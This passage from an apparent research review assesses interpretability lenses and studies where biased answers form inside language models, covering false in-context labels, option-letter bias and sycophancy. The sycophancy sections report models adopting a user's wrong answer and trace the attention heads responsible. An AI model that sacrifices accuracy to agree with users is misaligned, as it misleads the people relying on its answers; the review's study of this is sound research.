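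By design, this test penalises a lens that predicts the output. It shows that the tuned lens is a poor tool for finding intermediate concepts, but it doesn't show that the lens's early answers are always premature. When the lenses were instead scored on agreement with the model's final prediction, the tuned lens did best at every depth and the Jacobian lens did worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the model.

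Interventions give better evidence that the Jacobian lens finds directions the model uses. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. In models of three sizes, swapping one intermediate concept for another also changed the answer more often when the swap used the Jacobian lens's directions.

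Another result supports the explanation for skipping ahead. Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for words that span several tokens, using the model's average state just before it outputs each word. Like the tuned lens, the template lens relies on correlation with the output, and it also sometimes skipped ahead to the answer in early layers.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a later version, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey. This lens sorts a layer's states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the averages with weights fitted to bring out the intermediate steps of labelled tasks. This may give cleaner readings, but the weights are fitted to examples of what the lens is meant to find. A study of in-context errors would therefore need to exclude its own task from the fitting data.

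### Attempts at replication

The reviewer, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 passages, and judged that the core claims held up. They replicated the results of the multilingual and typing-error tests, but not those of the poetry and arithmetic tests. The reviewer thinks the weaker model or mistakes in the replication could explain the failures.

On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer's own direction always worked at least as well. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. If the answer was already present alongside the intermediate concept, a lens that showed the answer early would have been accurate. The replication compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens but not with a tuned lens, so it doesn't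 directly test the objection about skipping ahead.

In the failed GPT-2 replication mentioned earlier, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version and 22 of 23 in the medium one. That alone doesn't contradict the Claude results, where the Jacobian lens also did worst on next-token prediction. But on GPT-2 it was also worse at predicting the following five tokens, which should have been its strength. The logit lens already works well on GPT-2, and the test didn't look for intermediate concepts, so the result mainly shows that the Jacobian lens is not a better choice for every model and purpose.

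According to the review, much of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage comes from including effects on later tokens, and versions restricted to a single token beat the logit lens only mildly. For in-context errors, the relevant word is usually the next token, so the Jacobian lens may have little advantage over the logit lens for reading a label at the end of a prompt.

### What averaging removes

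Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the size of the lens's response is the product of three quantities:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect on the final state. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The first, $\rho_\tau$, is high if the effect stays similar across later token positions, as it might for a document's topic, and low if it changes from word to word. The second, $\rho_c$, is high if the effect is similar in different contexts. A direction can have a large effect on every prompt and still get a weak response if those effects point different ways and cancel in the average.

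Ostrow and colleagues' example of a context that changes effects is the rule "today is opposite day", which is close to what permuted labels do. In the earlier example, $s$ stood for the review's sentiment and $r$ for the labelling rule, each either 1 or −1. Suppose the model's final lead for "positive" is $s \times r$. A small increase in $s$ changes the lead at a rate of $r$. If 95% of the text used to fit the lens follows the usual labels, the average rate is

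$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.9.$$

A small increase in $r$ changes the lead at a rate of $s$, which averages to zero if the two kinds of review are equally common. The lens therefore gives the lead as $0.9s$. As with the tuned lens in that example, its output does not reflect the reversed labels until a later layer combines the two facts.

Ostrow and colleagues tested a similar case by training a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a key sometimes inverted the displayed value of a hidden variable. The lens ranked the hidden variables in the predicted order, but the variable whose effect should have cancelled completely had a much higher $\rho_c$ than the theory predicted for an ideal predictor. Transformers may turn some context-dependent information into a common form, so that less of it cancels. All the experiments used toy models, so it is unclear how much a large model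 would lose.

None of the comparisons above used false demonstrations. In a related case, *Silent Dissent* (2026) applies the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to agents that give in to a majority, and finds that they still represent their original premise. Those agents are misled by what other agents say rather than by wrong labels, so the result doesn't show what happens to a right answer under permuted labels. The available Jacobian lens for Gemma came from the base model, so the study fitted a new one to the instruction-tuned model it was testing. This is a useful precaution because the lens depends on every later layer, which further training can change.

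### Information that a lens doesn't show

A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage set in the past with two different questions. When they asked for the next word, "past" never appeared in the Jacobian lens, although Claude's prediction had the right tense. When they asked when the events took place, which required Claude to name the tense, "past" appeared in the lens while Claude read the passage.

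Function vectors are a more direct test because they show that a state can encode a task without encoding a readable answer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), Nadaf took the average last-token state on prompts with correct demonstrations and subtracted the average on prompts with none. Adding this vector to the model's state on a new prompt can make it do the task, such as giving antonyms or past tenses, without any demonstrations.

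When Nadaf applied the unembedding to these vectors, the top tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct outputs for the task, even for vectors that produced more than 90% accuracy. The vectors worked best in early layers (2 to 8), while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. Demonstrations with false labels might similarly leave a rule in the state at layer 5 that the lens would not show as a label until more than twenty layers later.

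The study also compared steering with the logit lens on 72 combinations of twelve tasks and six models. It counted a task as steerable if accuracy with the vector exceeded 10%, and as decodable if, at the best layer, the lens ranked the correct token in its top ten for more than 10% of examples.

| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Steerable and decodable | 58 |
| Steerable but not decodable | 10 |
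| Decodable but not steerable | 3 |
| Neither | 1 |

The ten gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. For capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, while the lens recovered at most 5.6% of the answers. That maximum came at layer 32, the last layer, where the lens returns the model's actual output. Nadaf took these readings without the steering vector, so the model was not about to output the capital, and there may have been no answer for the lens to detect. The scoring also differed, because the lens had to recover the answer's first token, while steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens.

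Reading the steered runs is a fairer test, and the results depended on the model. When Nadaf added the vector, the share of readable answers rose from 1.2% to 91.8% for object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral, but stayed below 8% for capital cities in Llama. Nadaf suggests that in Llama the vector redirects attention or the MLPs without writing the answer in a readable form. The answer may also have started after the first generated token.

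Nadaf then checked whether a correction for each layer would close the gaps. In this check Nadaf counted 14 gaps instead of 10, apparently because the task of reversing a sentence's sentiment was scored differently. Thirteen remained after the correction. The exception, naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Llama, rose from 4.7% to 12.8%, just over the threshold.

These were the diagonal translators described earlier, which can't mix dimensions. They had about 8,000 parameters per layer in Llama, against nearly 17 million for a full translator. Nadaf also trained them to reproduce the final state rather than the final predictions, and that objective favours whatever varies most in the state over the small part that identifies the answer. The layers with the largest corrections tended to become less readable. The result rules out a difference in scale or offset as the explanation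 for most of the gaps, but a full tuned lens might close some of them.

A more flexible decoder did find some of the missing information, which was present in a form that the unembedding could not decode. Nadaf trained a small neural network to recover the answers from unsteered states, and a second one on shuffled answers as a control. The first network closed five of the original ten gaps. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, it put the correct answer in its top ten 91% of the time at layer 38 of 42, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens.

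For object colours, the network scored above 80% in every model, but the control did as well or better. There are so few common colours that a decoder can do well without any information about the object.

### What Patchscopes finds that the logit lens doesn't

Li and colleagues compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, which inserts a state into another prompt, on 8,864 steps of written reasoning. At the middle layers, Patchscopes detected the correct answer when the logit lens did not in 24.4% of steps, and the logit lens never detected a correct answer that Patchscopes missed. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, meaning that it may miss an answer but rarely detects one that Patchscopes doesn't.

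However, the two methods disagreed just as often at the last layer, where Patchscopes alone found the answer in about 24% of steps and the lens alone in 1.5%. The lens output at that layer is the model's own next-token prediction, so it can't be a misreading. In the middle of a chain of reasoning, the next token is usually not the final answer, even if the state contains that answer. Patchscopes also runs the inserted state through more of the model, which could complete a calculation that was unfinished in the original state. The 24% therefore counts steps where the two methods measured different things, rather than errors by the logit lens.

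In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-14B was solving a problem whose answer was 16. The lens assigned the answer a probability of 0.00 at the step where the model wrote the inequality that gives 16, and 1.00 at the next step, where it wrote that the minimum was therefore 16. The answer appeared in the lens's output when the model was about to state it as a conclusion, after the reasoning that produced it.

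### What a visible or missing answer licenses

If the logit lens shows the wrong label at some layer, and vocabulary bias doesn't explain it, the state already favours that label in the form the output uses. If the tuned lens shows it, it is safer to conclude only that the label had become predictable from the state. The Jacobian lens supports the claim that strengthening what is in the state would, on average, make the label more likely at the current position or later in the text. With all three lenses, only an intervention can show whether later layers use that information on this prompt.

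When the label is missing from a lens's output, we can conclude only that the state does not favour the label in a form that lens can decode. The stronger claim that the label is absent from the state needs the kind of positive control described earlier, preferably with a decoder that can recover information the unembedding can't.

If the tuned lens shows the crossover at layer 11 and the logit lens shows it at layer 17, the wrong answer was predictable by layer 11 and in the model's output format by layer 17. Layers 11 to 17 are a sensible place to start intervening. The search should also include earlier layers and the positions of the demonstrations, because the false rule may have been present there in a form that could not be decoded with either lens.

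## Where do biased answers form when the prompt is one-sided or contradictory?

A prompt can push a model towards a wrong answer without teaching it a consistent false rule. For example, the demonstrations may all share one label, one may contain a mistake, or the user may mention which answer they believe is right. In lens readings, the wrong answer usually appears in the second half of the model, but experiments that alter the model's states often show that it originates several layers earlier.

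### Eight demonstrations with one label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tests six base models (models without instruction tuning) on short descriptions of dogs and cats, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog". In the one-sided condition, all eight demonstrations have the label "cat" and the test item describes a dog. The model is right if it gives "dog" a higher probability than "cat". In the control, both labels appear equally often.

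| Model | All labels "cat" | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

Accuracy on some of the controls is barely above chance, but 0% is far below it, so the models must be answering "cat" systematically. Three of the models also did tasks on sentiment, temperature and size, and identical labels lowered accuracy by at least 64 points in every combination of model and task.

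Liu also found that a single demonstration labelled "dog" raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last and had no effect when it came first. Inferring the rule "always answer cat" could be a sensible response to eight examples that all have that answer, but it can't be the whole explanation, because one counterexample refutes the rule wherever it appears.

### Does Llama have the right answer in its middle layers?

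Liu applied the logit lens to the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. At layers 9 to 11, accuracy is about 100% whether the prompt's labels are identical or balanced. It then falls to 0% by layer 14 with identical labels and ends at 49% with balanced labels. Liu concludes that the middle layers compute the right answer and the upper layers override it.

However, these readings cover only dog items, so a lens with a fixed preference for "dog" in the middle layers would also score 100%, like the biased lens in the earlier example. This explanation is hard to dismiss because the control's accuracy halves even though its labels favour neither answer. If the lens's preference faded with depth, accuracy would start at 100% for any prompt and then move to the accuracy of the model's real answers, as both curves do.

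Liu replies that both conditions use the same lens and the same target word, so a systematic bias can't explain the difference between them. This defends the difference well, but the claim that the middle layers represent the answer rests on the 100% figure, which is the same in both conditions.

Reading cat items too, and comparing margins as well as accuracy, would settle the matter, as with the dog and cat controls described earlier. Repeating the one-sided test with all-"dog" labels and cat items would then show whether a correct answer of "cat" also disappears in the late layers. Liu ran this reversed test and found accuracies of 0% to 10%, but those figures come from the final answers of four Pythia models, not from lens readings in Llama.

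Part of the collapse may be a general shift towards "cat". Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration measures a model's preference on an input without content, such as "N/A", and corrects for it. This raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on the animal task from 0% to 60%. Liu counts the remaining 40 points as genuine fixation, but the same model reached only 56% with balanced labels in the main comparison. On a negation task, the correction left accuracy at 0%, so the shift doesn't explain everything.

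The two lens curves also separate briefly at layer 3, well before they meet again at 100%. A fixed preference can't produce that separation, so the safest conclusion is that the labels have begun to affect the last position by layer 3. It is less certain whether they later overturn a right answer.

### Restoring the answer by patching

To find the layers responsible, Liu used activation patching, which copies an internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. At the last token of the one-sided prompt, Liu replaced the output of a layer's attention heads with their output on a balanced prompt ending in the same test item. The measure of success is how much of the lost probability of "dog" comes back:

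$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{identical}}}{P_{\text{balanced}} - P_{\text{identical}}}.$$

In Pythia-1B, patching layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 for the balanced prompt. The average recovery was 98.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 112%. Liu also tried all 560 sets of three layers. The average set recovered 18%, and the set of layers 7, 10 and 11 ranked second. All ten of the best sets included layer 7. Patching the MLP in layer 7 or layer 11 recovered at most 6%, so the effect of the labels seems to reach the last position mainly through attention.

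The effect is more spread out in Llama-3.2-1B. The best single layer, layer 14, recovers only 6.7%, while the best three recover 42% and the best five recover 89%. Liu points out that layer 14 falls within the late drop in the lens reading. But the best five also include layers 7, 9 and 10, which come before the drop, along with layer 15. The patching results therefore don't confine the cause to the layers where the answer visibly changes.

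Liu adds that patching all 16 layers recovers 100%, but that result is practically guaranteed. Both prompts end in the same token, so once every attention output at that position matches, everything else computed there matches too.

Recovery is calculated from probabilities, so a low single-layer figure can understate the layer's contribution. Suppose the margin is −3 with identical labels and 0 with balanced ones, and five layers each account for 0.6 logits of the difference. Patching one layer moves the margin to −2.4 and, if only the two labels are considered, raises the probability of "dog" from 0.047 to 0.083. That is 8% of the way to 0.5, although the layer accounts for 20% of the difference in logits.

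Patching four of Pythia-1B's 128 heads recovered 87.6%. But when Liu zeroed the heads that most directly favoured "cat" over "dog", the probability of "dog" stayed near zero and accuracy with balanced labels fell. This can happen if other heads compensate for the zeroed ones.

### Labels that mean nothing

The obvious explanation for the collapse is copying, perhaps by something like the false induction heads in GPT-J. Liu tested this by labelling eight demonstrations with nonsense words drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". There was no single label to copy, but four models still put 42% to 67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". When every label was "foo", that word received more than 92%.

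Liu infers that the models treat the labels in the prompt as the complete list of allowed answers. The result counts against the idea that one repeated label determines the output, but it counts less against copying in general. If several heads each copy whichever label they attend to, or one head divides its attention among the demonstrations, the output will be a mixture of all the labels in the prompt.

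The tiny probability of "dog" is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a version of the task with four animals, the correct answer had a probability of at most 0.002 even without demonstrations, although the models usually ranked it first among the four. A value below 0.002 after nonsense labels therefore doesn't show that the demonstrations suppressed "dog". Knowing whether "dog" still ranked above "cat" would be more informative.

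The labels in the prompt also don't strictly limit the model's answers. Leaving a label out makes it less likely, but how much less depends heavily on the model. When Liu used only "cat", "bird" and "fish" as labels and tested on dogs, "dog" still received 35% of the probability in Llama-3.2-1B and 41% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 56% and 82% when it was among the labels. In Pythia-1B, it received only 3.5%.

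### One wrong demonstration among several correct ones

When every demonstration has the same label, the prompt favors one answer. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied prompts whose demonstrations contradict each other. In their main task, a question mark stands for an unknown operation. Three demonstrations might show addition ("8 ? 6 = 14", "3 ? 5 = 8" and "9 ? 4 = 13") while a fourth shows subtraction ("7 ? 2 = 5"). The model then has to work out "6 ? 3". In a second task, an invented word means "purple" in most demonstrations and "blue" in one.

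Without demonstrations, accuracy on the arithmetic task was 32% to 42%, about what guessing among three operations would give. The model has to get both the right rule and the wrong one from the prompt, whereas it can recognise a favourable film review without demonstrations.

Across four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, one wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points, and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy still fell when the prompt had seven correct demonstrations and one wrong one. When a model's answer changed from right to wrong, the new answer used the wrong demonstration's operation 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with about 50% expected from a random choice between the two wrong operations.

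Jiao and colleagues trained a probe for each operation at every layer to detect whether that operation appears anywhere in the demonstrations, even once. When one demonstration was wrong, the probes detected both the right and the wrong operation, and the signal emerged mostly between layers 5 and 20. Both operations do appear in such a prompt, so the result shows that the models encode the wrong demonstration's operation, but not that they already represent it as a candidate rule for the final question.

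Jiao and colleagues changed the question for the lens readings, asking which operation the symbol represents and giving the choices "plus", "minus" and "multiplication". The lens shows almost no probability for either rule until late in the model, when both rise together. The table gives some of the readings, with layers counted back from the last one Jiao and colleagues show.

| Layer | Right rule, no wrong demonstration | Right rule, one wrong demonstration | Wrong rule, one wrong demonstration |
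|---|---|---|---|
| 11th from last | 0.027 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 9th from last | 0.232 | 0.154 | 0.126 |
| 5th from last | 0.624 | 0.517 | 0.297 |
| Last | 0.532 | 0.393 | 0.221 |

Jiao and colleagues interpret this as two phases, with the conflict arising in the early and middle layers and the late layers working to resolve it. On average, the right rule has the higher probability as soon as either probability is more than negligible, and this remains true through the last layer, so the averages don't show a right answer being overturned.

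It is also unclear how closely these readings relate to the errors. In the accuracy tests, the models reasoned step by step for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. The lens captures a single prediction, made before any of that reasoning and in response to a different question. A model could predict the right operation at that point and still choose the wrong one during its reasoning.

### Two kinds of head, with uneven effects

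Jiao and colleagues then looked for attention heads involved in each phase. Their "vulnerability heads" attend strongly to one demonstration's position and change their output a lot when that demonstration is wrong. Each head's score is the product of these two quantities, and the highest-scoring heads are mostly in the early and middle layers. "Susceptible heads" are those whose direct support for the right rule over the wrong one, measured by direct logit attribution, falls most when a wrong demonstration appears. They are mostly in late layers.

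The susceptible heads appear in late layers partly because of how the study measures them. Direct logit attribution only detects what a head contributes directly to the output logits, and early heads tend to write information that later layers still have to process. A high susceptibility score doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, since the output of any head that reads the demonstrations should change when one of them changes.

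Removing heads is a better test of whether they matter. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on the arithmetic task with a wrong demonstration after removing 5, 8 and 10 heads.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6 / 4.9 / 8.5 | 10.3 / 8.4 / 8.2 | −0.9 / −2.3 / −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9 / 0.9 / 1.6 | 1.6 / 1.9 / 1.9 | −0.4 / −2.1 / −4.2 |
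| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 / 11.1 / 8.2 | 0.9 / 4.3 / 1.3 | −0.7 / −2.2 / −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 / 4.6 / 2.0 | 1.3 / 2.0 / 1.4 | −0.9 / −2.6 / −4.9 |

These are relative changes, so the largest, 11.1%, would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%. Eleven of the 24 results for the chosen heads are less than twice their stated margin of error, and removing more heads sometimes helps less. But removing random heads always hurts, so the chosen heads clearly differ from the rest. They account for only a fairly small part of the problem, especially in Qwen3-4B.

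Some of the susceptible heads may play a role across tasks. In Qwen3-4B, ten of the top 20 were the same in both tasks, compared with four for vulnerability heads. Removing the top ten susceptible heads identified in the invented-word task improved arithmetic accuracy by 3.8% on average across models.

Jiao and colleagues chose not to use activation patching to find the susceptible heads. They argue that patching an early head with its output on a clean prompt removes the conflict before it reaches the late heads, so the early head would wrongly appear to help resolve it. That is a fair reason not to identify the second phase by patching alone. But patching could still show at which layer the wrong demonstration starts to affect the answer, which neither the probes nor the lens can establish.

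### A preference for option A

Some biases depend more on how the prompt lists the answers than on what it claims. Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, found that GPT-2 models often choose option A in multiple-choice questions even when it is wrong. GPT-2 XL, the largest model, did so on 17% to 98% of items, depending on the dataset, and the second largest did so on at least 97.6% of items in each of the five datasets. The bias also appeared when the questions and options were random words.

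Li and Gao applied the logit lens to each MLP's output at the last token and compared the logit of "A" with that of the right letter. The strongest push towards "A" comes late: at layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, 20 of 24 in Medium, 34 of 36 in Large, and 37, 38 and 44 of 48 in XL (numbering from 0). Unlike in overthinking, where late layers make the answer worse, the MLPs in the last one or two layers favour the right letter, but too weakly to cancel the earlier push.

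An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with weights that depend on the input. Li and Gao found vectors in these layers that promote "A" and related words, and edited them one at a time. If $w_A$ and $w_{\text{right}}$ are the unembedding rows for "A" and for the right letter, the edit is

$$v \rightarrow v - w_A + 8\,w_{\text{right}}.$$

For several of the vectors, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This is weak evidence that the vector caused the bias, because the edit adds eight times as much of the other letter as it removes of "A". The added term is written "B/C/D/E", which elsewhere in the paper means the correct letter for the item. If it means the same here, the edit adds the correct answer to the model's activations, which would explain how GPT-2 Small could score 100% on a test of common sense. The test sets also contain no items where A is correct, so moving the model away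 from "A" can only raise its accuracy.

The size of the added term affects accuracy. On ARC, a set of school science questions, one edited vector in GPT-2 Medium gave 57% accuracy with a weight of 8, 43% with 7 and 29% with 6, though the amount of "A" removed stayed the same. A cleaner test would remove only the "A" component and include questions where A is right.

In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by removing biased components without adding anything. They looked for MLP vectors and attention heads that affect the labels and favour one of them by nearly the same amount on every input. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 16 attends mostly to the last demonstration, even after the demonstrations swap places. Another head in the same layer tends to attend to the demonstration whose label is right for the test item, and by itself would have classified 35 of 40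 items correctly. A layer can therefore contain both a source of bias and a source of the right answer, and a lens reading of the whole layer would show only their sum.

Removing the biased components raised average accuracy over twelve datasets from 67.1% to 70.5% in Llama-2-7B and from 72.5% to 75.5% in Llama-2-13B. In the 7B model, removing only the heads raised accuracy by about 2.6 points, compared with 1.3 for removing only the MLP vectors. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions in ARC and MMLU improved less, by 1.2 and 3.1 points in the 7B model and by less than 0.3 points on both in the 13B model. A constant preference for one letter seems to explain few of the 13B model's errors on these questions.

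### When an early "A" is not an error

A lens can also show "A" at an earlier layer when the model's final answer is right. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied only questions that models answer correctly. When they replaced the usual option letters with Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. Olmo switched abruptly to the right symbols at layer 29 of 32, and Qwen did so at layer 23 of 28. With the usual letters, Qwen also had an early preference for "A" at layer 20, which Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest may come from how common the token is.

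The study also compared the lens with patching, using two versions of a question with the right option in different positions and copying the last token's state from one run into the other. In Olmo, copying the state after layer 24 was enough to change the chosen letter, but the lens showed the letter's largest gains at layers 26 and 29. The information that decided the answer was therefore in the state at least two layers before it had its main effect on the logits.

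### Deference to a user's opinion

The user's opinion can also bias an answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to MMLU questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models chose the named option 63.7% of the time on average. Having the user claim to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 points.

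Wang and colleagues then used the logit lens to score each option at every layer, on a scale from 0 for the option with the lowest logit to 1 for the option with the highest. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stands out in the first ten layers. Scores for prompts with and without a user's opinion diverge between layers 16 and 19, with the right answer pulling ahead when there is no opinion and the user's answer pulling ahead when there is one. When the prompt contains an opinion, the right answer never gains a strong lead, so the lens shows a preference for it failing to form rather than being overridden later, despite the paper's title. The scale doesn't show the size of a lead, since the top option scores 1 whether it leads by five logits or by 0.05.

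To test for causation, Wang and colleagues copied a state from the run without an opinion into the run with one, which reduced sycophancy by 36% in Llama. They did this at layer 32, the last layer, where they found the greatest difference between the two prompts, although elsewhere they put the peak near layer 23. Replacing the final state mostly replaces the answer, so the experiment can't show where the opinion took effect.

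*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) pat

ches every layer of the same Llama model, using science questions that the model answers correctly by itself but gets wrong when the user names a wrong option. The lens readings resemble those of Wang and colleagues. All four options stay near 25% probability through layer 16. After that, the right letter rises sharply when the user gives no opinion, and the user's letter rises when they give one.

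In their patching experiment, they copied the last token's state from the plain prompt into the prompt with the opinion. As a control, they also copied it into a prompt without an opinion in which two options had swapped letters, so that the right answer changed from D to B, for example. Both target prompts change the model's letter, but only the first does so because of an opinion.

When the letters are swapped, copying the state has almost no effect until layer 17, where the original letter suddenly returns. This confirms that the model selects its letter at about the layer where the lens first shows one. When the prompt includes the user's opinion, copying the state starts to restore the right answer at about layer 12. The state at the last token must therefore contain something about the opinion by then, about five layers before any letter stands out in the lens.

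Chen and colleagues traced this early signal to a small set of attention heads before layer 17. When the prompt included an opinion, probes could recover the user's answer from these heads' outputs much better than they could recover the right answer. Later heads carried the letter the model was about to give, whether or not the prompt included an opinion. Removing a few of the early heads eliminated most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

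Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the questions had no options, so the heads don't just carry an option's letter. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) gives another reason not to generalise. It found that sycophancy on factual questions and sycophancy on matters of opinion have similar representations in Gemma-3-12B but more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B.

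### Early divergence, late override or competition?

The three main cases give different pictures of how a biased answer forms.

| Prompt | First sign of the bias | Wrong answer in the lens | Is a right answer visible first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical labels (Llama-3.2-1B, 16 layers) | Layer 3, from the lens | Dominant by layer 14 | Apparently, unless the lens favours "dog" |
| One wrong demonstration (four models) | Layers 5 to 20, from probes | Late layers | No, both rules rise together |
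| User's opinion (Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers) | About layer 12, from patching | After layer 16 | No |

Early divergence is the most consistent pattern, although the evidence for it comes from three different methods. A late override of a right answer appears only when all the demonstrations have the same label, and it is the least certain finding for those prompts. Competition between the two rules best describes what happens with contradictory demonstrations, since neither rule starts with an advantage.

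Part of the difference may come from the answers themselves. "Dog" is a natural word to associate with barking and fetching sticks, so a lens can show it before the model has used the demonstrations. A letter such as "D" has no connection with helium until the model has matched the option to its place in the list, which happens after layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even if helium were already the model's answer at layer 10, a lens that compared only the four letters would not show it. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the early accuracy similarly disappeared. It would therefore be worth checking the lens for the word "helium" as well as the letter before concluding that an opinion stopped the right answer from forming.

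## Can the shape of a trajectory reveal that an answer is wrong?

The shape of a trajectory can reveal a wrong answer to some extent. Classifiers trained on lens readings from every layer separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance, but no single shape indicates an error across models and tasks.

Most of the experiments so far compared lens readings with a known right answer. Someone who asks a model a real question doesn't have that answer, and can only look at when the prediction changed, when it settled and how confident the model was at each layer.

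### How often predictions change in ordinary text

Most early predictions change, so a change alone is not a sign that the answer is wrong. Gupta and colleagues cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and used the tuned lens to compare each layer's top token with the model's final choice. Across four models, later layers replaced roughly 60% to 80% of the early top tokens. When the early top token was not among the thousand most common tokens, later layers replaced it almost every time.

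Much of this follows from how little information an early state contains. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses are among the ten most common tokens, but those tokens make up about 33% of the final predictions. At least 42% of all predictions therefore have to change, even if the model never makes a mistake. To check whether the training loss had caused this pattern, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers.

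Late changes are normal too, so a detector that flagged every one would also flag correct answers. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Arithmetic can take even longer. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a model in which the right answer to a large addition problem emerges around layers 35 to 40 and rises sharply at the final layer, 44. For smaller sums, it emerges as early as layer 26.

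### Prediction depth

Belrose and colleagues summarise a trajectory with one number, the prediction depth, which is the layer after which the top answer stops changing. If $\hat{y}_k$ is the top answer at layer $k$ and $L$ is the last layer, then

$$\text{depth} = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}_k = \hat{y}_L \text{ for every } k \geq \ell\}.$$

In the three-layer example, the top answers were "negative", "positive" and "negative", so the depth is 3. Layer 3 is also the crossover layer, but finding the depth, unlike finding the crossover, doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

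To test whether depth measures difficulty, Belrose and colleagues used 143 evenly spaced training checkpoints of Pythia 12B. They compared each question's depth with the point in training after which the model's answer no longer changed. Questions whose answers stopped changing later in training also tended to have greater depth. The rank correlation was positive on all eleven tasks listed, from 0.16 on RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another) to 0.66 on PiQA (everyday physical reasoning). With depths from the logit lens, the correlation was lower on eight of the eleven tasks and negative on two.

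However, neither quantity depends on the answer being right. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, the model scored 21%, below chance, and the correlation was still 0.50. Default answers could partly explain this. If a model picks the same option whenever it finds no better answer, it may settle on that option early in training and at an early layer.

In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) gave five models multiple-choice questions from eleven datasets. They used the tuned lens to follow the probability of the letter each model finally chose. That probability jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, but after the jump it was consistently lower for wrong answers.

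The shared timing may be due more to the format than to the questions. The sycophancy experiments showed that option letters stand out in Llama-3.1-8B only after about layer 16. If a model can't name a letter before then, its answers to easy and hard questions will both appear to settle around that layer.

Kim and colleagues also calculated the correlation between depth and being wrong for 85 combinations of model and dataset. It was positive in 81, so wrong answers usually settle a little later, but it was below 0.3 in 58 and never above 0.49. (The share below 0.3 is 80% in the paper's text but 68% in its table.) If half the answers are wrong and depths follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that a random wrong answer settles later than a random right one about 67% of the time. This makes the AUROC, the usual score for a detector, about 0.67, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5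 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In factual recall, wrong answers may even emerge earlier than right ones. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) reports that right answers rise steeply in the middle to later layers, while wrong ones tend to start from shallower layers. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that the first token of a long answer needed more layers than a one-token answer when the model was right, but not when it was wrong. They suggest that producing a false fact takes less computation. A rule that treats late answers as suspect might therefore help a little on exam questions but do harm on factual recall.

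### Classifiers trained on whole trajectories

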